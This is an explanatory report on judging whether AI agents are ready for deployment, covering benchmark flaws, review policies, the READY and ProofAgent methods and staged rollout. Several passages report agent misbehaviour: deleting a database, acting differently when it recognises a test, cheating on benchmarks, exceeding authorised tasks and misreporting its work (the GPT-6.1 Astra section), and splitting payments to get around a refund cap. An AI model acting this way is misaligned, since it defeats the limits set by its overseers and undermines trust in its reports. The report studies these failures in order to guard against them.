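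Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to different ones. But a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness failed in much the same ways, so a fault in the original harness probably doesn't explain the result. Stronger models have appeared since, but the study still shows how a narrower test could have misled. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve. A benchmark that covered only the engineering would probably have ranked these agents as capable researchers.

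A web agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's Operator and its rival Browser Use both reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that the benchmark covers only 15 sites and that many of its tasks have shortcuts. A crude agent that ran one Google search and opened a result solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks.

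The team then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites. The crude agent could solve about 22% of these tasks. Human graders found that Operator completed 61%, the most of the six agents tested. Browser Use did worse than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Inflated scores may also rank agents wrongly, because the flaws in an evaluation don't seem to help every agent equally. Operator and Browser Use scored about the same on WebVoyager, but on the harder tasks one beat SeeAct and the other lost to it. METR's maintainers also found the quality of GPT-5's code much lower than that of Anthropic's models, a difference that test scores don't show. Rates of cheating and memorisation vary between models too.

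The 61% is now out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 completes 92.8% of Online-Mind2Web tasks using only screenshots, and a newer agent from Browser Use leads the benchmark's list in Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* with 97.0%. Much of this is surely real progress, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the graders have changed. Steel.dev warns that human graders, Xue and colleagues' automatic judge and other teams' judges can give the same agent different scores. Xue and colleagues' judge agrees with people about 85% of the time, so the choice of grader could change the top scores by several points.

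Independent results are older and much lower. The best agent listed in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 with SeeAct, completed 42.3% of the tasks. It uses an older model and a simpler harness than the current leaders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the grader. Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard could have provided a newer check, but the university has stopped adding models while it concentrates on reliability.

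### Whether the test conditions resemble use

An agent can be tested on the right tasks in a setting that is too easy. Rabanser and colleagues name three agents that failed in deployment after their owners had judged them capable in internal assessments: the Replit agent that deleted a database, the Operator agent that bought eggs, and a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Three well-known failures can't show how often this happens, but several differences between tests and use make it likely.

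The simulated customer in *τ-bench* has no money at stake, and it lies or changes its mind only when scripted to. Real customers leave out details. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ambiguous requests in which models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing required detail instead of asking for it. A booking system will usually reject an invented booking code, with no harm done, but it might process an invented refund amount.

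Websites and other interfaces also change more in use than in most tests. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's environment when it is released, so that later scores remain comparable. Xue and colleagues prefer live websites because that is where people will use the agents, but tasks on live websites can go out of date. When they checked 650 tasks from an older benchmark, 47% had become impossible or had outdated solutions. Freezing the environment avoids this problem, but a frozen test can't show what an agent does when a payment company redesigns its refund page. When the Princeton team made small changes to names and formats, most agents' accuracy barely fell, but a redesigned process is a much bigger change.

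Live tests also leave things out. Xue and colleagues excluded sites that block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs or similar protection, so an agent that completes 97% of the remaining tasks could still be unable to open a partner airline's website.

Test data is usually tidier than a company's own. TechTarget's *AI demos are not enterprise deployment plans*, a commentary for software buyers, says that companies can run pilots with small teams, cleaner data and isolated environments, and that messy records and unusual cases then appear in production. This is plausible, though the article offers no measurements. For example, every booking in the refund agent's test database might have one fare and one payment card, while the live database might include a fare split between a card and a voucher, or two records for the same passenger.

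The article also describes an agent that had favourable conditions from the start. Aeropuertos Argentina, which runs 35 airports, uses it to combine weather and runway data, send alerts and draft work orders for clearing snow. The company reports that the agent cut administrative time by 90%. The agent has a narrow job, its data comes from systems the staff already trust, and people make the final decision. An airline whose refund agent works under such conditions has more reason to expect its pilot results to last.

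A score can also include human help that isn't apparent from the number. Ding and colleagues asked a junior engineer to complete 25 of their deployment tasks by directing Claude Sonnet 5. Together they solved 23 (92%), while the model alone solved 18 (72%). The engineer worked in a richer harness, so judgement alone may not account for the gap. The sample is also small. The results differed on only seven tasks, and the engineer succeeded on six of them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Still, a buyer who saw only the 92% and then ran the agent without an engineer could be badly disappointed.

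Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that they had helped the agents by patching a bug in the harness, extending the deadline by a day and asking them to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable. This help did not change the verdict, but readers can take it into account. If a published score did not disclose such help, readers could not tell whether the agent had worked alone.

Some agents also recognise that they are being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and an agent could have identified the benchmark from the folder names in Princeton's harness. An agent that follows rules more carefully during a test would look more reliable than it is in real use. Neither METR nor Princeton measured this effect. It may be difficult to prevent, since Kirgis and colleagues consider it increasingly unrealistic to hide an evaluation from a capable model and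 chose to tell their agents about it.

### Evaluations that understate an agent

Faulty tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. OpenAI's study of SWE-bench Verified, besides finding memorised answers, audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
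|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

One problem requires a tool that reads Python type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so an agent fails if it names its function something else, even if its solution is otherwise perfect.

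The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, or 82 problems. If all of them were impossible to pass, the maximum score would be 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 passed some nearly impossible problems, apparently with help from memory, so memorised answers can inflate the same score that bad tests lower.

Epoch AI had earlier given a lower estimate of the share of flawed problems, 5–10%. METR's maintainers looked at a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. These findings don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. A flawed test lowers an agent's score only when the agent's solution is otherwise correct, and many solutions to the hardest problems are wrong anyway.

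OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer programming tasks, and then audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were again too strict and rejected correct solutions, while others were too weak and passed incomplete ones. An AI-assisted review found weak tests in about 4% of the tasks, and human engineers found them in 9%.

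An agent can also fail because its harness lacks something it needs. The Princeton harness that exposed GAIA's answers lacked software for reading spreadsheets, so the agent failed every task that came with an Excel file. The agent could also open files but had no function for saving them. Princeton found and fixed these faults while checking for cheating, but a team that investigates only suspicious successes could easily miss them. Even with a harness that had no known bugs, GPT-6 Astra performed far worse on ARC-AGI-3 than it did with better memory.

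Limits on time and steps have a similar effect. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, agents could typically make about 40 tool calls per task and work for 20 to 35 minutes. The seven models failed 313 of their 952 attempts, and 103 of the failed attempts ended when the agent reached a limit. In 38 of those 103, the service already built and ran. If all 103 had succeeded with higher limits, the average success rate would have risen from 67% to 78%. That is an upper bound, because some of these agents would probably have failed anyway.

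More resources don't always help. GPT-5.6 Luna never reached the step or time limit in that experiment, yet it solved only 63% of the tasks. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study left more than half of their model budget unspent, despite instructions encouraging them to use it. A larger budget would not have fixed the main weakness in either case.

Understating an agent's abilities also causes problems. An airline may reject an agent that would have worked well in a better harness. The stakes are higher when developers use the same tests to look for dangerous abilities. OpenAI bases some of its safety decisions on coding benchmarks, and a score that is too low could lead it to release a model with too few safeguards. But evidence that an agent can do more than its score suggests is evidence only of capability, so it gives the airline no reason to raise the $500 cap on refunds.

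Wrong passes and wrong failures can cancel out in an agent's total score and still mislead anyone who uses the results to decide which tasks to give it. Suppose a test of 100 kinds of refund wrongly passes an airline's agent on ten and wrongly fails it on ten others. The total score is right, but an airline that used the results to divide the work would give the agent ten kinds of refund it can't handle and give its staff ten that the agent could have done.

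## Deciding whether an agent is ready to deploy

An accurate test score isn't enough to decide whether the airline should deploy its refund agent. An agent that handles 95% of requests correctly may be good enough to draft replies for an employee to edit, but not to pay refunds of any size with nobody checking. The agent is ready if the evidence indicates that it will fail no more often than the airline can tolerate, given its task, its privileges and the oversight it works under.

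Changing any of the five can change whether the agent is ready. If the airline caps each refund at the fare on the booking, the same model may become ready, because the cap prevents the most expensive mistakes and the airline can tolerate more of the cheap ones.

### Assistance and automation

In assistance, a person checks the agent's proposal before it takes effect. In automation, the agent's output takes effect unless someone steps in. For example, an agent might get 50 of 1,000 refunds wrong. If employees check its proposals and catch 80% of the errors, 10 wrong refunds go through, compared with all 50 under automation when no one steps in.

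Assistance also saves less work than automation. If an employee needs six minutes to handle a refund by hand and one minute to check the agent's proposal, assistance cuts the staff time for 1,000 requests from 100 hours to about 17. Automation would save those 17 hours too. Assistance saves no time if checking a proposal takes as long as doing the job, and it is effectively automation if employees approve proposals without reading them.

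### How companies deployed agents in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the best study of current practice, found that agents are used mostly to assist people. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey with 306 responses, gathered between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

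| Finding about deployed agents | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Runs fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |
| Developers use people to evaluate its output | 74% | 31 |
| Developers use a language model to evaluate its output | 52% | 31 |

The 74% is the share of respondents who used human evaluation. Pan and colleagues describe these teams as depending primarily on it, but respondents could select several methods, so the figure doesn't show how many relied on it most. With 31 answers, the true share could be from about 57% to 86% even if the respondents were a random sample.

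The study did not sample teams at random. The researchers started with teams they already knew and recruited survey respondents through Berkeley events, an industry meetup and social networks. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies' policies kept them from taking part. The study also covers systems that reached a pilot or production, and failed projects may have used short runs too, so it can't show whether short runs made the systems succeed.

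The interviews give a better idea of how teams coped with unreliable agents. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the structure of their workflows in advance. One team's agent could investigate faults and write bug reports, but engineers made any changes to the live system. Fifteen teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B tests. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked "core technical performance" as their top challenge. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that reliability is the main obstacle, although the category also includes the ability to serve more users.

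### Signs of growing autonomy

Newer data suggest that some users have since given agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth was confined to a small number of very long turns.

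Experienced users also supervise differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The higher interruption rate could also come from harder tasks. These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't by themselves show a trend over time.

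Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents and found that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and a manual check found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because it is impractical for people to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

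Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people allow them. It notes that METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes. It also warns that the first figure measures human working time and the second measures the agent's. The comparison is also weak because the model fails about half the time on five-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Users may therefore be right to withhold some of that autonomy.

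All of these data come from one provider and end in early 2026, and about half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but in law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's work may take considerable effort. Anthropic says this could slow the growth of trust, and it considers it an open question whether those fields will follow software engineering.

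### Which 200 requests to review

The airline can check only some of the refunds. Say it receives 1,000 requests a day, the agent would get 50 of them wrong, and staff have time to review 200 before payment. The agent's stated confidence may help staff choose which 200 to review.

| Review policy | Failures found | Failures left | Reviews per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | – |
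| 200 requests at random | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 200 requests with the lowest confidence, if they include 30 failures | 30 | 20 | 6.7 |

Reviewing a random fifth of the requests finds a fifth of the failures. Using useful confidence scores to choose which requests to review would halve the number of undetected failures without any extra work, although the agent would be no more accurate.

Twenty failures a day are easy to tolerate if the agent only writes drafts. An employee reads each draft before sending it, and if a bad one takes three minutes to rewrite, the rewriting takes an hour a day. If the agent issues refunds, twenty wrong ones a day add up to about 7,300 a year, and whether the airline can accept them depends on how much a typical one costs.

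Reviewing the other 800 requests would find the last 20 failures, or one for every 40 reviews. If a review takes a minute and staff time costs $30 an hour, finding each failure costs $20. The extra staff would be justified if the average loss per failure were above $20. Paying $321 instead of $312 costs the airline $9, so a full review to catch such errors would cost more than it saved. Paying $312 to the wrong person costs far more than $20. The airline should set a separate limit for rare, severe failures, such as sending one customer's personal details to another.

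The airline has options besides hiring. If 10 of the 20 remaining failures are wrong amounts, code that compares each refund with the booking could stop them without any review. If the failures cluster in certain categories of request, the airline could leave those categories to staff.

### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewers

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) that turns this kind of calculation into a test. The method qualifies an agent only in combination with a particular task, review policy and reliability target. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

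In the tested version, the evaluator runs the agent on a set of representative cases and records its confidence and whether it succeeded on each. She uses half of the cases to find the confidence threshold that requires the least review while exceeding the target by at least five percentage points. She then applies the same threshold to the other half. The combination qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If she adjusts the threshold after seeing these results, she needs new cases to test it.

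The reliability and the cost per case are:

```
reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h
cost        = agent's cost + (1 − c) × cost of a review
```

Here c is the share of cases the policy accepts without review, a is the success rate among those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. In the refund example with confidence scores, 780 of the 800 unreviewed requests succeed, so a is 97.5%. If reviewers make no mistakes, h is 1 and reliability is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 1, or 98%.

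Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the agent has to determine from a patient's records whether she developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They set the target at 76% and assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right. Five of the results show how the method works:

| Agent's model | Success rate alone | Share of cases needing review | Lower bound on reliability | Qualifies at 76%? |
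|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well. GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the evidence was too weak to rule out a true value below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five levels of confidence, and no threshold short of full review met the target with the margin included.

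Review shares at a single reliability target give only a rough comparison between agents, because an agent with few distinct confidence levels may have to overshoot the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and was better at ranking its own answers, yet it needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave an estimated reliability of 87.4%, far above the target.

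These results also suggest that the refund example is optimistic. Finding 30 of the 50 failures in the least confident fifth of requests takes a discrimination score of about 0.71, and only one of the 16 agents, built on Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored that high. With GPT-5.4's score of 0.60, the 200 reviews would find only about 20 of the 50 failures.

The biggest weakness is the assumption about reviewers, whom nobody observed. If the airline's reviewers also got only 90% of cases right, partial review could do harm:

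| Review policy | Failures left if reviewers are perfect | Failures left if reviewers get 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 50 |
| 200 at random | 40 | 60 |
| 200 with the lowest confidence | 20 | 40 |

Random review makes results worse in the last column because reviewers get only 90% of cases right, while the agent is already right on 95% of the requests that reach them. This calculation may underestimate the accuracy of reviewers who only approve or reject a proposal, and it fits best where the reviewer decides the case afresh. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and they calculate how accurate reviewers must be for each agent to qualify. Reviewers must get at least 67.7% of cases right for Sonnet 5 to qualify, and at least 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

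A target of 76% is also very low for medical work, since it allows nearly one wrong verdict in four. At a target of 85%, every agent needed review for more than 90% of cases. This is partly due to the test's design. With the five-point margin, a target of 85% requires 90% in the first half, which is the most the assumed reviewers can deliver.

The experiment covers one workflow, counts every wrong verdict equally and places the review after the agent has finished. Reviewing at the end suits an audit, which changes nothing until someone acts on it. For refunds, the harness would have to collect the agent's confidence and hold the payment until the review is finished. Chatrath and colleagues describe how to extend READY to review during a run, but they haven't tested this on a large scale.

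### A readiness score tested on twelve configurations

Other researchers have tried to reduce readiness to a single score. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, argues that companies rely too much on demonstrations and behavioural tests, and proposes the ProofAgent Index. It combines four scores from 0 to 100: how the agent behaves in tests (E), the quality of its instructions, tools and reference material (Q), evidence that it complies with applicable rules (C), and the company's arrangements for approving, monitoring and stopping it (G). With equal weights, the index is their geometric mean:

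```
index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)
```

A low score on one part lowers the index more than it would lower an ordinary average. Some findings, such as a critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence, also cap the index at 64. An agent needs 65 for a conditional release and 85 to count as fully ready.

Bousetouane tested the index on twelve configurations, which combined two fields (healthcare and finance), three models and either a poor or a good set of instructions, tools and controls. Each configuration received an index based on 25 turns of conversation designed to cause errors, then took a separate ten-turn exam. Four passed and eight failed. Across all pairs of one passing and one failing configuration, the passing one had the higher index 98% of the time, counting a tie as half.

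Bousetouane reports that the behaviour score alone achieves only 80% on this measure, and uses the difference to argue that capability isn't readiness. The published scores contradict that figure. All four passing configurations scored at least 96 for behaviour, and none of the eight failing ones scored above about 52, so behaviour alone separates them perfectly. The cap had no effect, because every configuration it applied to was already below 57. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that adding compliance and governance to the index improves its predictions.

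The outcome is also weak, because ten adversarial turns from the same test software don't show how an agent performs in service. Twelve configurations are too few to establish much about others. Bousetouane also works for the company that develops the index, as the paper discloses.

A larger test in the same paper is more useful. Over 10,000 turns, the strongest of the three models made errors in 49% of turns with poor instructions and tools, while the second strongest made errors in 0.5% with good ones. The good setup improved many things at once, so we can't tell which ones mattered. The models are also old. But the result supports judging an agent in the setup it will use. The paper's argument for reporting the parts separately is also sound, because a missing off switch is a reason to delay a release whatever the other scores are.

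### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for similar reasons. It had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the decision followed internal tests in which the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

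According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help and less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits. An agent that looks for a way around every obstacle will complete more tasks, but it will also try to get around limits that were set on purpose. If the refund tool rejects a payment above $500, a persistent agent might split it into two smaller ones.

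Inaccurate reports make the problem worse because reviewers may rely on them. In READY's terms, h falls, and the agent may no longer qualify even if it completes more tasks.

OpenAI's decision was also harder than an airline's, because an airline knows what job its agent will do, what the agent can access and who will check its work. OpenAI intended the model for ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex, where customers decide most of these things, so it had to plan for customers who would give the model broad privileges and supervise it carelessly. The same model might have been ready for a narrow job with read-only access.

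Jain said OpenAI sets a very high bar for models it releases to users, but gave no numerical threshold in the remarks these outlets quote. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that the company gave no new release date when it confirmed the decision. Outsiders therefore can't judge how far the model fell short. OpenAI paused training that month after an incident with a different model.

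### Releasing in stages

An airline doesn't have to make the whole decision at once. It can give the agent more privileges as evidence accumulates:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the airline can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Propose refunds while staff handle requests as before | How often its proposals match the staff's decisions |
| Approval | Request refunds that an employee must approve | How often it fails on live requests, and how often reviewers miss it |
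| Limited automation | Pay refunds up to $100 when its confidence is high | Which failures occur when nobody checks |
| Wider automation | Pay refunds up to the fare on the booking | How often rarer and more expensive failures occur |

To measure how often reviewers miss errors, the airline needs a second check on some of the refunds they approved. It should also decide beforehand what result would allow the agent to advance, including how many live requests that result must cover, because a good first week can otherwise seem like enough evidence.

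Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released agents to their own employees first, because errors there do less damage and experts are close by. Results from each early stage can still be misleading. Employees may describe a problem more clearly than customers do, and a stage limited to refunds under $100 may include few family bookings or split payments. At 1,000 requests a day, a failure that affects one request in 10,000 will appear about once every ten days, so a week's trial has about an even chance of missing it.

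### Monitoring and testing again

Once the airline issues some refunds without review, it needs to keep measuring the failure rate among them. Reviewing only the least confident requests doesn't show how many of the confident ones fail. Two teams in Pan and colleagues' study send low-confidence outputs to experts and also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

The airline could set aside 20 of its 200 daily reviews for such a sample. If 20 of the 800 unreviewed refunds fail each day, the sample will contain a failure about every other day. If that failure rate doubles, staff should find about 14 failures in two weeks instead of seven. Random checks can therefore detect a gradual decline, but they are too slow for sudden faults, for which the airline needs faster signals such as total refunds per hour, repeated payments on one booking, or complaints.

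Anthropic recommends more monitoring after release, but the airline will have to do much of it itself. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into a single run, and only the airline can connect a tool call to the refund that followed and the complaint a week later.

A change to the agent or its surroundings can also make earlier evidence out of date. Chatrath and colleagues set out how much of the evaluation to repeat:

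| What changes | Example for the airline | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The target, the review assumptions or the costs | Reviewers turn out to miss more errors than expected | Recalculate the review policy from existing records |
| The definition of success | A correct refund must now include a written explanation | Score the saved runs again, if they contain the messages |
| The model, harness, tools or mix of requests | The payment company changes its date format | Run the agent again and repeat the qualification |

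A new model needs a full retest even if it scores higher on benchmarks. In one of Pan and colleagues' case studies, an upgrade could break existing workflows, so the team kept older models running alongside new ones. The confidence threshold may also stop working, because 90% confidence can correspond to a different success rate in the new model. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the airline may not know to retest, so it should ask for a fixed version where one is available.

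The retest can begin with saved requests on a copy of the booking database, where mistakes do no harm. The airline can then send 5% of live requests to the new version, with an employee approving each refund, and leave the rest with the old one. If the new version handles 50 requests a day, it would need six days to reach the 299 consecutive successes that support a claim of 99% reliability. If it fails during that time, the airline can return those requests to the old version, as long as the provider still offers it.
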